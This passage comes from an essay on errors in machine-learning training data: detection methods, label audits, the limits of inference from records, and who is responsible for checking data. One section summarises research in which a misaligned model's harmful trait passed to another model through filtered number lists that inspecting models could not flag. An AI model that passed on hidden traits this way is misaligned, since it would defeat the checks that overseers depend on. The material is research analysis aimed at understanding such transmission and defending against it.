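The evaluation used one month of data from each of two recommendation pipelines. It measured precision, the share of alarms that were justified, with the threshold set so that the method caught 90 per cent of bad days. Compared with an existing method for general data, by Redyuk and colleagues, precision was 2.9 times as high on the first pipeline and 1.3 times as high on the second. The 2.1-fold gain in the paper's summary is the average of these two figures. Google's system was not the baseline, so the average does not measure improvement over it.

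The gain is also less certain than it looks. Under the strictest definition of failure, the first pipeline had only about five bad days in a month of about thirty. In the second pipeline, between 44 and 59 per cent of days were bad, depending on the definition, so an alarm that sounded every day would have been right about half the time. GATE's precision averaged over all thresholds was slightly lower than the baseline's in the second pipeline.

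What the method can find depends even more on how a bad day is defined. A day's data count as corrupted if a model retrained on them performs worse the next day. In practice, Shankar and colleagues counted a day as bad if the model's loss rose, its probabilities became less accurate, or the number of clicks fell by more than a set amount. A real fall in clicks would therefore count as corruption, while thousands of false entries would go uncounted if they did not affect these measures. The method suits a company deciding when to stop a model update, but it does not check whether the data are true.

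Shankar and colleagues also found that anomaly detection becomes useless when corruption is frequent, because corrupted data are then no longer unusual. But the method can help locate a sudden fault. In one case, engineers had spent several days looking for the cause of a drop in performance. Most of the model's more than 10,000 features had at least one unusual statistic, but many features in the most unusual group concerned audio, which pointed to a bug affecting sound.

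### Finding suspect labels with a model

A classifier trained on the table can help find individual labels that do not fit the rest. Curtis Northcutt, Lu Jiang and Isaac Chuang developed the best-known method in *Confident Learning* (2021). It divides the table into parts and predicts the labels in each part with a model trained on the others, so that no row's label influences its own prediction. For each category, it averages the probability that the model gives that category across the rows recorded under it, and uses this average as a threshold. Among the categories whose thresholds a row's probabilities reach, the method picks the most probable. If that is not the recorded category, it treats the label as suspect.

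Suppose the glucose readings are precise, but the clerk has flipped a random tenth of the labels. A perfect model of the recorded labels gives everyone at 126 or above a 90 per cent chance of being recorded as having the condition, and everyone else a 10 per cent chance. Of the 1,774 people recorded as having the condition, 871 really have it and 903 are healthy. Their average probability is 49 per cent, which is the threshold for "has the condition". The threshold for "does not have it", calculated the same way, is 89 per cent.

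A healthy person recorded as sick has a 90 per cent probability of the label "does not have it", which is above the threshold. The method therefore flags all 903 of them. It also flags the 97 sick people recorded as healthy, and so finds all 1,000 wrong labels without flagging a correct one. The method does much worse with two tables from earlier examples, even if the model still fits the recorded labels perfectly:

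| Table of 10,000 people | Wrong labels | Wrong labels flagged | Correct labels flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precise readings, a random tenth of labels flipped | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0 |
| Precise readings, labels from the outdated sheet | 620 | 0 | 0 |
| Readings from the cheap meter, correct labels | 0 | 0 | About 170 |

The outdated sheet produces no flagged labels because a model can predict its labels exactly. With the cheap meter, some healthy people have high readings and some sick people have low ones, so their labels look wrong even though the error is in the readings. Deleting or reversing the 170 flagged labels would make a correct column worse.

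A person should therefore check the labels that the method flags. In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021), Northcutt, Anish Athalye and Jonas Mueller applied confident learning to the test sets of ten widely used collections of images, text and audio, and asked online workers to judge the suspect labels. On average, the workers confirmed 51 per cent of the flagged labels as errors. From this, the researchers estimated that at least 3.3 per cent of labels were wrong on average across the ten test sets, and at least 6 per cent in the validation set of ImageNet, a large collection of photographs.

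These are minimum figures because the workers saw only labels that the method flagged. The figures would have left out mistakes that follow a predictable pattern, like those from the outdated sheet. The audit also covered test sets, which researchers often check more carefully than training sets.

A later audit avoided this limitation by having people re-examine questions whether or not a model had flagged them. In *Are We Done with MMLU?* (2024), Aryo Pradipta Gema and colleagues rechecked 5,700 questions from MMLU, a popular multiple-choice test for language models that covers 57 subjects. They estimated that 6.49 per cent of the test's questions contained errors. In virology, 57 per cent of the questions they examined did. The errors included unclear questions and questions with more than one correct answer, as well as wrong answer keys. This method takes far more human work per question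 than checking only those a model flags, but it can find mistakes that a model would have learned to reproduce.

### Why the records alone cannot settle it

An earlier example showed that two clinics with different cut-offs can produce identical tables, and so can two clinics with different error rates. Suppose 1,000 patients are alike on every recorded feature, and 10 per cent are recorded as having a condition. In clinic A, 10 per cent really have it and every label is correct. In clinic B, 14.3 per cent have it, but a clerk randomly records three in ten of those patients as healthy. Since 0.143 × 0.7 is 0.10, each patient has a 10 per cent chance of being recorded with the condition in either clinic.

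If the patients are independent of each other, the probability of any particular column of m labels containing k recorded cases is

0.1^k × 0.9^(m − k)

A test is a procedure that turns the records into an answer, possibly using random numbers. Any given set of records is as likely in clinic A as in clinic B, so any given answer is too. A test that correctly reports errors in clinic B 80 per cent of the time will also report them 80 per cent of the time in clinic A, where there are none. Increasing m does not change this.

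Many other combinations fit equally well. Half of all cases could be missing, in which case the true rate would be 20 per cent. If the clerk can also invent cases, perhaps nobody has the condition and 10 per cent of healthy people have the wrong label. To tell clinic A from clinic B, the caller has to assume something about the clerk or obtain one more piece of information:

| Further information | Clinic A, no errors | Clinic B, three in ten cases missed | What the caller must assume |
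|---|---|---|---|
| A specialist re-examines 62 people recorded as healthy | Finds no missed cases | Finds at least one, with 95% probability | The specialist is right |
| A second clerk, as accurate as the first, labels all 1,000 people | Records the same 100 cases | Records about 100 cases, of which 70 match the first clerk's | The clerks miss cases independently |
| A log shows what happened to each form | All 1,000 forms arrived | 300 forms were lost, and the software entered "healthy" | The lost forms are typical |
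| The clerk also labelled 200 people who certainly have the condition | Recorded all 200 | Recorded about 140 | The clerk misses these people as often as others |

The specialist's sample is a trusted subset, a small part of the data whose labels the caller has good reason to believe. In clinic B, about 43 of the 900 people recorded as healthy (4.8 per cent) have the condition. If 62 of the 900 are picked at random, the chance that all of them are healthy is 0.952 to the power of 62, or just under 5 per cent. Careful examination of 62 people can therefore reveal that there are missed cases, which a million more records from the same clerk could not. It would typically find only about three, however, so estimating the error rate well would take a larger sample.

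With two clerks, the caller can estimate the number of cases without knowing the truth about any patient. The second clerk recorded 70 of the first clerk's 100 cases, which suggests that the second clerk finds about 70 per cent of all cases. If those make up 100 people, the total must be about

100 × 100 / 70 = 143

Ecologists use the same calculation to estimate animal populations from two rounds of trapping. The calculation fails if the clerks tend to miss the same people. If both overlook faintly printed forms, they might agree on 90 cases, and the estimate would fall to 111. If both work from the same outdated sheet, they will agree completely even though they are both wrong.

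The log is an example of provenance, information about where data came from and what happened to them on the way. Here it shows that 100 cases came from only 700 forms, which gives 14.3 per cent directly. It can also reveal a systematic mistake that repetition would miss, such as a laboratory's use of an old definition. But logs can be incomplete, and somebody has to keep them before anyone knows they will be needed.

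The caller can test the clerk on people who certainly have the condition, and some statistical methods look for such people in the table itself. Suppose the clerk never invents cases and misses the same share in every group. If one group of patients has a recorded rate of 95 per cent, the clerk cannot be missing more than 5 per cent. To conclude that the clerk misses exactly 5 per cent, the caller must also know that everyone in that group has the condition. The caller cannot learn this from the records, because they would look the same if only 95 per cent of the group had the condition and the clerk missed no one.

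### Assumptions built into the tools

Automatic cleaning tools need a source for the information that the training data lack. BoostClean, which Sanjay Krishnan and colleagues introduced in 2017, chooses from a collection of methods for detecting and repairing errors. It selects the combination that makes the trained classifier most accurate on a separate test set, whose labels it treats as correct. This can be a sensible use of a small trusted subset, but it fails if the test labels contain the same mistakes as the training labels.

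Suppose the glucose test set also comes from the outdated sheet, and one of the available repairs correctly relabels everyone between 120 and 126. Without the repair, the learned cut-off is 120, which matches every test label. The repair moves the cut-off to the correct value of 126 but lowers agreement with the test labels to 93.8 per cent, so a tool that selected repairs by test accuracy would reject it.

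Confident learning does not need a trusted test set, but Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang assume that the chance of a wrong label depends only on the true category. The clerk who flips a random tenth of labels satisfies this assumption, but the outdated sheet violates it because all its mistakes fall between 120 and 126. The patients in clinics A and B have identical features, so a model gives them all the same 10 per cent probability and cannot pick out the missed cases.

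Similarly, methods that correct a loss function require known error rates. Shankar and colleagues cite a survey finding that most data-quality tools require a "gold standard" of correct data, and observe that companies often do not have one. Their own method instead uses the company's recorded clicks and model performance to decide which days were bad. A caller who applies any of these tools must therefore check whether its assumption is true, or accept the risk that it isn't.

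### Harmful data without a wrong entry

A dataset can also pass on an unwanted trait even when none of its entries are false. Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues showed this in *Subliminal Learning* (2025). They instructed a language model to love owls and had it continue lists of numbers. After removing outputs that broke the required number format, they trained a copy of the original model, without the instruction, on the remaining lists. When asked for its favourite animal, the original model without the instruction named the owl about 12 per cent of the time, and the trained copy named it more than 60 per cent of the time.

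In a more worrying version, the lists came from a model that had been trained to behave badly. The researchers removed numbers with unpleasant associations, such as 666, but the copy trained on the filtered lists still gave harmful answers to about one in ten ordinary questions. Copies trained on lists from normal models almost never did. The researchers also asked language models to inspect data for signs of the hidden trait, but the models could not detect it reliably.

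The researchers demonstrated a similar effect in a small digit classifier with one output for each of the ten digits and a few extra outputs with no assigned meaning. They trained one copy on handwritten digits, then trained another to imitate only the first copy's extra outputs on images of random noise. The second copy classified more than half of the test digits correctly, although it had seen neither digits nor their labels. This worked when the two copies had the same starting values. The researchers also prove that if a model starts from the same values as another, small training steps to imitate the other's outputs move it towards the other in general, whatever those outputs are about.

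This is hard to describe as measurement error, because each number in the lists is exactly what the first model produced, and there is no true number it should have been. Comparing the lists with those from an ordinary model might show that the digit frequencies differ, but not that the difference has anything to do with owls. The danger also depends on the learner, since the effect largely disappeared when the second model came from a different family. A caller would need to know which model produced the data and whether it is related to the one being trained.

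*Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning* (Simon Schrodi and colleagues, 2025) traced most of the trait's transmission to a small number of places in the data where models with different preferences would have written something different. Leaving these places out of the training mostly removed the effect, but finding them requires access to the models, not just their output. Small changes such as paraphrasing the prompts also usually suppressed the effect, so a caller who distrusts the source of such data may be able to make the data safer without finding the signal.

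## The argument that the caller is responsible

No software could have found the laboratory's outdated sheet from the table alone, but someone who phoned the laboratory might have. Under the claim introduced at the start, checking was the job of the caller, meaning whoever passes the training set to the learner. A caller who skips this check is responsible for the mistakes that errors in the data cause the classifier to make. The claim is trivial in one sense of "responsible" and doubtful in others.

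### Four kinds of responsibility

In *Punishment and Responsibility* (1968), the British legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart separated these meanings with the story of a sea captain who drank too much and lost his ship. The captain was responsible for the safety of everyone on board because that was his job. He was responsible for the loss of the ship because his conduct caused it, though he claimed that winter storms were responsible. The courts found him legally responsible, and he was morally responsible for the deaths. Storms can be responsible only in the causal sense, since they have no duties and nobody can punish them.

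| Kind of responsibility | Question | Answer for the outdated sheet |
|---|---|---|
| Causal | Whose acts helped to bring the mistakes about? | The laboratory, the analyst, the library maker and the clinics |
| Role | Whose job was it to prevent them? | Whoever the hospital and the laboratory agreed should check the labels, if anyone |
| Blame | Who did wrong without a good excuse? | Perhaps a laboratory manager who ignored a notice about the new cut-off |
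| Liability | Who must pay compensation or a penalty? | It depends on the law and the contracts |

A person can have one of these kinds of responsibility without another. An employer may have to pay for an employee's mistake without having done anything wrong, and a captain is responsible for the passengers' safety even on a voyage where nothing goes wrong.

The claim that the caller is responsible is true but trivial if it means only that the caller helped to cause the classifier's mistakes. The analyst's decision to train on the table did help to cause them, but so did the laboratory's sheet, the library that made the training possible and the clinics' decision to use the result. The more interesting claim is that checking the data is the caller's job, and that a caller who neglects this job without a good excuse is to blame for the mistakes.

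### The argument

The case for that conclusion has four steps, which are again a reconstruction:

1. The learner's guarantee has a precondition, which is that the training data are correct.
2. A component is not at fault for a bad result if its precondition did not hold.
3. The caller can tell whether the data are correct.
4. Whoever can tell should check.

If all this is true, the caller should check, and nobody can fault the learner when the caller doesn't. But that isn't enough to blame the caller for the classifier's mistakes. The laboratory can also tell which cut-off its sheet shows, so by the same argument it should check too.

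The neglected check must also be one that would have exposed the error, such as asking for the cut-off. Suppose the analyst carelessly skipped the usual schema check on the table from the outdated sheet. That check would have found nothing, because the laboratory had always used the same sheet, so the patients would have received the same wrong results even if the analyst had run it.

### Whether the guarantee requires correct data

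Preconditions are part of design by contract, a method developed in the 1980s by Bertrand Meyer, who designed the programming language Eiffel. The programmer who writes a routine states what must be true of the input (the precondition) and what will then be true of the output (the postcondition). For a square-root routine, the precondition might be that the input is not negative, and the postcondition that the output squared equals the input. If another program passes it −4, the postcondition no longer applies, and the bug is in the calling program.

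In *Designing Machine Learning Toolboxes*, Király, Löning and colleagues (2021) draw on Meyer's method to state what a classification learner requires and guarantees. The rows must be independent draws from one distribution, an assumption they call "simple but crucial". Success means a low average error on further draws from the same distribution. The statement does not mention whether the labels must be correct.

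The table from the outdated sheet therefore meets the precondition, and the learner satisfies its postcondition by returning 120.0. The first step of the argument, taken literally, is false.

A defender of this argument can reply that the caller wants a rule that is right about patients, not just about the laboratory's records. To infer that a rule that is right about the records is also right about patients, somebody has to assume that the recorded labels are true, or wrong only in ways that leave the best rule unchanged. The learner's guarantee does not cover this assumption, so whoever relies on the assumption needs a reason to believe it.

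This is a good reply, but it changes the argument. The caller's fault, if there is one, is now to have drawn a conclusion about patients that the records do not support, rather than to have broken an agreement with the learner. On this account, what the caller tells other people also matters. If the analyst reports only that the classifier agrees with the laboratory's labels, and the clinics decide on their own to treat its answers as diagnoses, the clinics have drawn the unsupported conclusion.

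The reason has to be better when a mistake could do more harm. Varshney and Alemzadeh define safety as reducing both the risk of harm, where the probabilities are known, and the uncertainty about harm, where they are not. Minimising average error reduces only the risk. They consider that enough where mistakes do little harm, as is usual in recommending films or placing advertisements, but not where a mistake can seriously hurt somebody. So an analyst who trains a model on unchecked diagnoses has probably done something wrong, while one who trains a film recommender on unchecked ratings may not have.

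### Whether a broken precondition clears the component

Many programmers write routines that test their input even when the documentation already states what the input must be. Meyer opposed this habit, known as defensive programming. If both the routine and the program that calls it test for negative numbers, one test is redundant, and every redundant line makes the software larger and adds another place where bugs can occur. He therefore held that a routine should not test its own precondition.

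Meyer also limited this rule in the second edition of *Object-Oriented Software Construction* (1997). Whoever writes a routine must publish its precondition, and the programs that use the routine must be able to evaluate that precondition. These contracts apply only between pieces of software. People and instruments can send anything, so a program needs separate input modules to check outside data before passing it on.

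Both sides of the argument can use these limits. A laboratory's labels come from outside, so somebody should check them before they reach the learner. Király and colleagues similarly treat data cleaning as outside the machine-learning framework. But no program can evaluate whether a label is true, so Meyer's rules would not allow "the labels are true" as a precondition.

#### What real libraries require

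Callers may also break preconditions that nobody told them about. In *What Kinds of Contracts Do ML APIs Need?*, Khairunnesa, Ahmed and colleagues (2023) looked for the unwritten requirements of four machine-learning libraries (TensorFlow, scikit-learn, Keras and PyTorch) on Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer each other's questions. They filtered tens of thousands of posts down to 1,565 and extracted 413 contracts. Each contract came from a post in which somebody had used a library wrongly and the accepted answer explained the correct use.

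The most common cause of trouble was an unacceptable input value. On average, 57 per cent of the violations made the program crash, and 15 per cent made it misbehave without any error message. The researchers sampled the Keras and TensorFlow documentation and found that it did not mention many of the incorrect uses. One contract required the rows of training data to be in random order. A scikit-learn user who was training a classifier in batches did not know this, which Khairunnesa and colleagues attribute partly to insufficient documentation.

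They also state a rule very close to the second step of the argument. If the calling program violates the contract, it is to blame for the bug, and if only the library violates it, the library's code is at fault. "Blame" here means identifying which code to repair. It does not imply that the person who wrote the call did anything wrong in Hart's sense, and a caller who broke an undocumented rule may have an excellent excuse.

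The study can't show how often callers train on false data. A crash gives the caller a reason to post a question, but a wrong label produces no crash or error message, so the caller has nothing to ask about. Khairunnesa and colleagues acknowledge the general limitation that they could find only contracts that appear in the posts.

#### Checks that the library maker can write

Software can easily test some preconditions. In *Design by Contract for Deep Learning APIs*, Ahmed, Imtiaz and colleagues (2023) added such tests to Keras, a library for building neural networks. One test runs just before training and stops with an error if the largest and smallest values in the features differ by more than 2. Neural networks often train badly on large numbers, and the paper's example uses digit images whose pixels range from 0 to 255. The error message advises the caller to divide the data by the largest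 value.

Ahmed and colleagues wrote 15 contracts. The annotated library detected the bugs in 259 of 272 faulty programs and raised false alarms on 18 of 257 correct ones. It took about 15 per cent longer to run, but callers did not have to add anything to their own programs. The test used collections of known bugs, mostly poor network designs and training problems, so the detection rate may be lower for other kinds of bugs.

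The range test can show that the numbers suit the network, but not that they are correct. The readings in the glucose table span more than 100 mg/dL, so the table fails even if every reading is right. If the caller follows the advice and divides every reading by the largest one, the table passes. The table that mixes two units then passes too, although its 2,000 readings in mmol/L are still 18 times too low compared with the rest.

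Still, these contracts weaken the second step of the argument. When software can test a condition, a library maker can write the test once for every caller. A library maker who omits the test and relies on the documentation has a weaker excuse than one whose learner was given a false label.

#### Trusting the component and trusting the system

Clearing the learner of blame also does not make the classifier safe. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, discusses a related problem in Arbital's *Handling adversarial errors*. He imagines asking an AI system whether the number of primes between 1 and 8,000 is even or odd. A supervisor checks the answer by asking the same question about each half of the range and seeing whether the answers are consistent. The supervisor then picks one half and repeats this until a single number is left, which is easy to check by hand.

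If the system wrongly treats 1 as prime and makes no other mistake, its answers are all consistent with each other, but the final answer is wrong. The supervisor discovers this only if the random path ends at 1, which has a 1 in 8,000 chance of happening. Christiano concludes that when a system would fail if its errors fell in the worst possible places, we should generally either find an assumption that rules out the failure or be sceptical of the system.

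He is writing about the learner's own mistakes, so applying his conclusion to bad training data is an analogy. It seems a fair one, since an attacker who controlled 5.8 per cent of the rows could make the true glucose cut-off impossible to find. The assumption that the table contains no tampered rows rules out this failure. A library maker who states that assumption in the documentation has protected the learner from criticism, but the patients are no better off unless somebody has reason to believe it.

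The defender's best reply is that no learner could do better, since two clinics with different true cut-offs can send identical tables. It would be unreasonable to fault a component for missing a difference that is not in its input. This is right about false labels, and the second step of the argument holds for them, but it does not hold for gaps, impossible ranges or badly ordered rows if the library could easily have tested for them.

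The choice of learner may affect how easily people notice an error that the learner itself cannot detect. Varshney and Alemzadeh recommend models that people can read, because a reader can then spot rules that reflect quirks in the data. In the table with two units, almost any clinician would notice the mistake if the model printed one cut-off of 7.0 and another of 126. A large neural network could fit the same mistake without showing it. The caller usually chooses which kind of model to train, so in this respect the caller's responsibility goes beyond checking.

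### Whether the caller can tell

No one can tell from a table alone whether its labels are true, so the third step of the argument depends on whether callers can get outside information to check them.

In *A Characterization of Prediction Errors*, Meek (2016) considers a "teacher" who supplies both the labels and the features. He assumes that a teacher who comes across a wrong label can correct it, though he notes that this may not hold in practice. Software cannot identify the wrong labels without the teacher's help. Suppose two patients have the same glucose reading but different labels. One of the labels may be wrong, or both may be right and the patients may differ on some test that the table leaves out. Meek shows that a program generally cannot distinguish these cases, and proposes that it find the smallest set of rows that contains an error and show it to the teacher.

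The proposal works if the teacher knows both what the labels should mean and how the classifier is failing. In the glucose example, no one person knows both, because the laboratory staff understand the sheet but only the analyst sees how the classifier performs. Interviews and surveys suggest that this separation is common.

#### Data cascades

In the best-known study of the subject, *"Everyone wants to do the model work, not the data work"* (2021), Nithya Sambasivan and colleagues interviewed 53 people who built AI systems for high-stakes uses in India, East and West Africa and the United States. They introduced the term "data cascade" for a series of harmful effects that starts with a neglected data problem and often comes to light much later. Of the people they interviewed, 92 per cent had experienced at least one data cascade.

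The 92 per cent figure can't be generalised to all AI projects, because the researchers selected people in difficult fields and relied on what they remembered and were willing to report. The study is also five years old. But it showed that the person who notices a data problem is often far from where it began, and later studies have looked at what happens in between.

#### Interviews and a survey from Amsterdam

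*Detective Work We Shouldn't Have to Do* (Wang and Groth, 2026) reports interviews that a University of Amsterdam team conducted with 14 practitioners in the European Union between April and December 2025. Most were data scientists, engineers or analysts, and four worked in legal and compliance roles. The interviewers asked about real problems and also presented invented situations, such as a promising dataset of unclear origin, so that participants could discuss awkward subjects without accusing their employers.

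Several interviewees would have needed a long investigation to tell whether their data were correct. A data science manager said that by the time data arrive from another team, "no one really knows who validated what". A data scientist at a bank joked that reconstructing a dataset's history would mean chasing five teams and seven tools. The teams that prepared the data often did not know which errors would matter to the model.

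In one organisation, the data team and the legal team each thought the other was overseeing certain procedures. Other interviewees knew about a risk but differed over what to do. Several said they would block a dataset of unclear origin until somebody explained where it came from. One admitted that they might experiment with it anyway to see whether it helped.

The same group surveyed 185 practitioners in 24 EU countries, most of them in November 2024. Wang, Irion and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Learning Practitioners' Views on Data Quality*, report how many selected each activity and problem from a list:

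| Activity or problem | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Fill in missing values | 66% |
| Match the data to the project's goals | 54% |
| Verify that data are accurate and reliable | 50% |
| Have problems with missing critical values | 43% |
| Have problems with missing documentation | 41% |
| Have problems with incorrect values | 33% |

More people filled gaps in the data than verified what was there. The 50 per cent who did not verify data do not necessarily work with unchecked data, because a colleague may do the checking. But missing documentation was a problem for two in five, and a caller needs documentation to find an error like the outdated sheet.

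Wang and colleagues asked people why they dealt with data problems. The most common reason, given by 68 per cent, was the possible effect on the model's measured performance. That concern would not lead anyone to find the outdated sheet, because a classifier trained on its labels scores almost perfectly on held-out rows with labels from the same sheet.

Both Amsterdam studies relied on self-reports and recruited largely through professional contacts. Large companies made up much of the interview sample and nearly a third of the survey sample. Small firms may differ, with fewer handovers between teams but also less time for checks. The interviews show how these failures occur, but 14 people are too few to show how often they do.

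#### A chain that nobody owns

For the newest of these studies, *Rethinking Data Quality for AI-Driven Systems*, Gopinath, Bosch and Olsson (2026) interviewed 16 practitioners from nine organisations between April and June 2026. Nine of the 16 worked on cars and other safety-critical systems, and the rest mainly on telecommunications, industrial automation, data services and large AI models.

Gopinath and colleagues found that teams were responsible for individual data sources, models or checks, but that "no role owns the chain" connecting them. A defect could therefore pass through several stages that each looked correct. This is the finding most damaging to the third step, because a caller may have no single person to ask. But it should not carry too much weight, because the paper attributes it to two of the 16 interviewees by interviewee number and does not count how many organisations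 had the problem.

One of those two, who worked on vehicle data, described an error that no inspection of the rows would reveal. In the most violent crashes, the impact destroys the recording hardware, so the team could study 10,000 recorded crashes and still be missing the most important tenth, which account for 95 per cent of fatal accidents. Every row may be correct, and only someone who knows how the recorder works would realise that crashes are missing.

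Another engineer worked with lidar data, three-dimensional laser scans of the road, in which labels show where the lane markings are. A script could not tell whether a label was in the wrong place, and there were too many labels for people to inspect. The team trained a first model on the labels and rechecked the scenes where it did worst. Like confident learning, this method misses mistakes that the model has learned to reproduce.

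#### What "can tell" requires

The defender can weaken the requirement so that the caller only has to be able to find out whether the data are correct or decline to train. This check may take little work. In the outdated-sheet table, 39 per cent of the people labelled as having the condition do not have it. If the analyst picks seven of these people at random and compares their readings with the current definition, the chance of finding at least one wrong label is about 97 per cent.

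This version of the third step is far more plausible, and it covers much of what the interviewees described. A caller who gets no answer from the laboratory can at least tell the clinics that nobody has verified the labels. But the seven comparisons require a correct definition and readings the analyst can trust, and the buyer of an anonymous dataset may have neither.

Declining to train a model takes authority as well as knowledge. One engineer in the Amsterdam interviews wanted to fix a model that worked badly for some groups, but the business wanted to keep it running, so fixing it became "a negotiation rather than a quality decision". If a junior analyst reports a problem and a manager orders the training to go ahead, the analyst may run the learner, but the manager has made the decision and bears most of the blame.

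### Whether whoever can tell should check

Suppose the laboratory can confirm the date of its sheet for £10, while relabelling a sample costs a hospital £200. If 50 hospitals train classifiers on the laboratory's labels, their checks cost £10,000 altogether. Under the fourth step of the argument, all 51 parties have a duty to check, which seems wasteful when a single £10 check would do.

Guido Calabresi, an American legal scholar, proposed a more economical rule in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970). It places the cost of an accident on the "cheapest cost avoider", the party that could have avoided the accident most cheaply. That party then has a reason to take precautions, and the others need not spend money on them. For the outdated sheet, the cheapest cost avoider would be the laboratory.

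But the laboratory does not know what the labels are for. An outdated cut-off might be harmless in a study of long-term trends, where a consistent definition matters more than a current one. In 1972, Calabresi and Jon Hirschoff restated the rule to allow for this, asking which party is best placed to compare the cost of accidents with the cost of avoiding them, and to act on the comparison. The caller is better placed to judge the harm a wrong label would do, although the laboratory can find one more easily.

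That suggests dividing the work. The caller says what the classifier is for and which definition its labels must follow, and the data producer confirms that the labels follow it. In the Amsterdam interviews, the teams that prepared data did not know which properties of the data mattered for the model's performance, so they could not have done their part until somebody told them. Under this division, a caller who never asks for the check has failed in a duty, even if the data producer should have carried it out.

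Calabresi's rule is about who should bear costs. It does not settle who deserves blame, since the cheapest cost avoider may have had no reason to expect an accident. The rule can still be a sensible guide to who should do a check in future.

#### Many hands

Giving the same duty to everyone can also mean that nobody carries it out. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum described this danger in *Accountability in a Computerized Society* (1996), using the existing term "the problem of many hands". One of her examples was the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave several patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. So many people had contributed to the machine and its use that it was hard to hold any one of them to account. She thought large organisations obscure accountability rather than remove it, and should take deliberate steps to maintain it.

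Adding a second checker can let more faulty tables through. Suppose a careful analyst working alone misses 20 per cent of them. If the laboratory also checks, but each side relaxes because it relies on the other and finds only half of the faulty tables, together they miss 25 per cent (0.5 × 0.5). Two independent checkers who were both as careful as the lone analyst would miss only 4 per cent. The legal and data teams that each thought the other was in charge are an extreme case, in which neither side checks.

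Wang and colleagues recommend naming a person or team as the owner of each aspect of data quality. Gopinath and colleagues go further and suggest that someone should own the evidence linking the data to the model and its decisions. In Hart's terms, both proposals assign role responsibility by agreement, so nobody has to infer who is responsible from who happened to be in a position to know.

There is still a good case for treating the caller as the owner of the check when nobody has named one. The caller handles all the training data, whatever their source, and is usually the last person to do so. After training, the deployer sees only a rule and its answers. The caller can also stop the process, or at least attach a warning to the result. This supports a weaker claim than the original: unless somebody else has agreed to do it, the caller should make sure that somebody has checked the data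 in a way that suits their intended use.

### Four cases

The argument works well for some errors and badly for others. In each of the following invented cases, a classifier gives wrong results because of its training data.

| Case | Who introduced the error | Could the caller have found it? |
|---|---|---|
| The caller's own typing error | The caller | Yes, by looking at one average |
| A bought dataset with a hidden unit error | The seller or the seller's source | It depends on the quantity |
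| A library that silently fills gaps with zero | The library maker | Only by testing the library or reading its code |
| A tampered public dataset | An attacker | Probably not, if the attacker is careful |

A clinic sends 2,000 readings in mmol/L and says so clearly. The analyst writes a line of code to convert them to mg/dL but types 1.8 instead of 18. The clinic's readings now average about 10, compared with 100 for everyone else. If the same line converts new patients' readings, the classifier will miss every case at that clinic, as with the unconverted readings in the earlier example.

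All four steps of the argument apply here, if the first is read as a condition for being right about patients. The learner could not have known what the analyst meant to type, and the analyst could have found the mistake by comparing two averages. The analyst caused the error, had the job of preventing it and has no obvious excuse. But this is an easy case because the caller is also the source of the error. People are usually responsible for mistakes in their own work, whether or not they have a duty to check what others send them.

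Suppose the hospital now buys the table. The seller's documentation gives the unit as mg/dL, but 2,000 of the 10,000 readings are in mmol/L. The seller bears much of the blame because it made a false statement and could have corrected it once for all its customers. But a simple chart would show that a fifth of the readings are below about 10, which anyone who knows glucose would recognize as impossible in mg/dL. An analyst who trained a diagnostic classifier without looking at the chart was careless too. Blame does not have to add up to a fixed total, so the analyst's carelessness does not excuse the seller.

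The caller is less responsible if the quantity is vitamin D. Laboratories report it in nanograms per millilitre or nanomoles per litre, and one nanogram per millilitre equals about 2.5 nanomoles per litre. A reading of 40 is ample in the first unit and low in the second, but it is an ordinary value in both, so a chart might show nothing strange, especially if the clinics' patients differ anyway. The buyer could still ask the seller how each clinic recorded its readings. If the seller answered falsely or did not know, an analyst who reported that uncertainty to the hospital would have done most of what anyone could reasonably expect.

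Suppose a hospital's table has 500 readings marked as missing. Scikit-learn's standard input check would reject the table by default, but the hospital uses another library, which replaces each gap with 0 without warning. About 48 of the 500 patients have the condition. A reading of 0 is below every possible cut-off, so the learner cannot avoid those 48 errors and still returns a cut-off near 126. In use, the classifier labels every patient with a missing reading as not having the condition, which is wrong for almost one in ten of them.

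In this case the caller is not at fault. The data it passed had gaps but no false values, and checking the data would have revealed only the gaps, which the caller already knew about. The software added the false values after the call. The library maker cannot blame a broken precondition either, because the software detected the gaps in order to fill them and could have stopped or printed a warning instead. Meyer would have allowed a routine to reject gaps or to accept them under a published rule, but not to change them without telling the caller.

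If the documentation clearly described the zeros, some of the responsibility would move back to the caller. How much would depend on how easy the description was to find, since Khairunnesa and colleagues found that library documentation leaves out many incorrect uses. Either way, a caller who planned to use the classifier on patients with missing readings should have tested it on a few of them.

An attacker changes some labels in a public collection of medical images, and a hospital trains on it. The attacker intended the harm and is the most to blame. Whether the caller shares the blame depends on what the caller could have done about the tampering, and the third step of the argument is weakest here.

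Some publishers provide a checksum, a short code computed from the contents of a file. If the hospital's copy gives a different code, the file has changed since its publication. Comparing the codes takes almost no effort, and a caller who ignored a mismatch would have a poor excuse. But the checksum does not help if the attacker changed the labels before the publisher computed it.

Having experts relabel a random sample is a more general test, but an attacker can make it expensive by changing fewer labels. If 1 per cent of the labels are wrong, the experts have to examine about 300 images for a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one wrong label. If the attacker needs to change only one label in 1,000, the experts have to examine about 3,000 images. The maintainers of the collection could record every change and who made it, which would protect all users at once, so the maintainers are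 probably the cheapest cost avoiders.

The caller cannot control those records but does choose which data to train on and for what purpose. An unverified public collection is good enough for a student exercise. But if a classifier will help diagnose patients and nobody can say where the collection's labels came from, the caller may be to blame for using the collection at all, rather than for failing to find the tampered rows.

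## What law and contracts require of each party

An analyst can be to blame for using a dataset of unknown origin even if doing so broke no law. The law has separate rules on the duty to check data and on liability for harm, so a party may have either without the other.

The European Union's AI Act sets duties for organisations that build, supply or use AI systems, and public authorities can fine those that break them. The EU's product liability directive gives injured people a right to compensation from manufacturers. Contracts between the companies involved settle much of the rest.

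### Who counts as the provider

The AI Act's rules on training data apply only to high-risk systems. Some of these are regulated products that need an outside assessment, such as many medical devices, or safety components of those products. Others serve one of the sensitive purposes the Act lists, such as employment, education or credit assessment. A film recommender is in neither group, so these rules do not require anyone to check its ratings.

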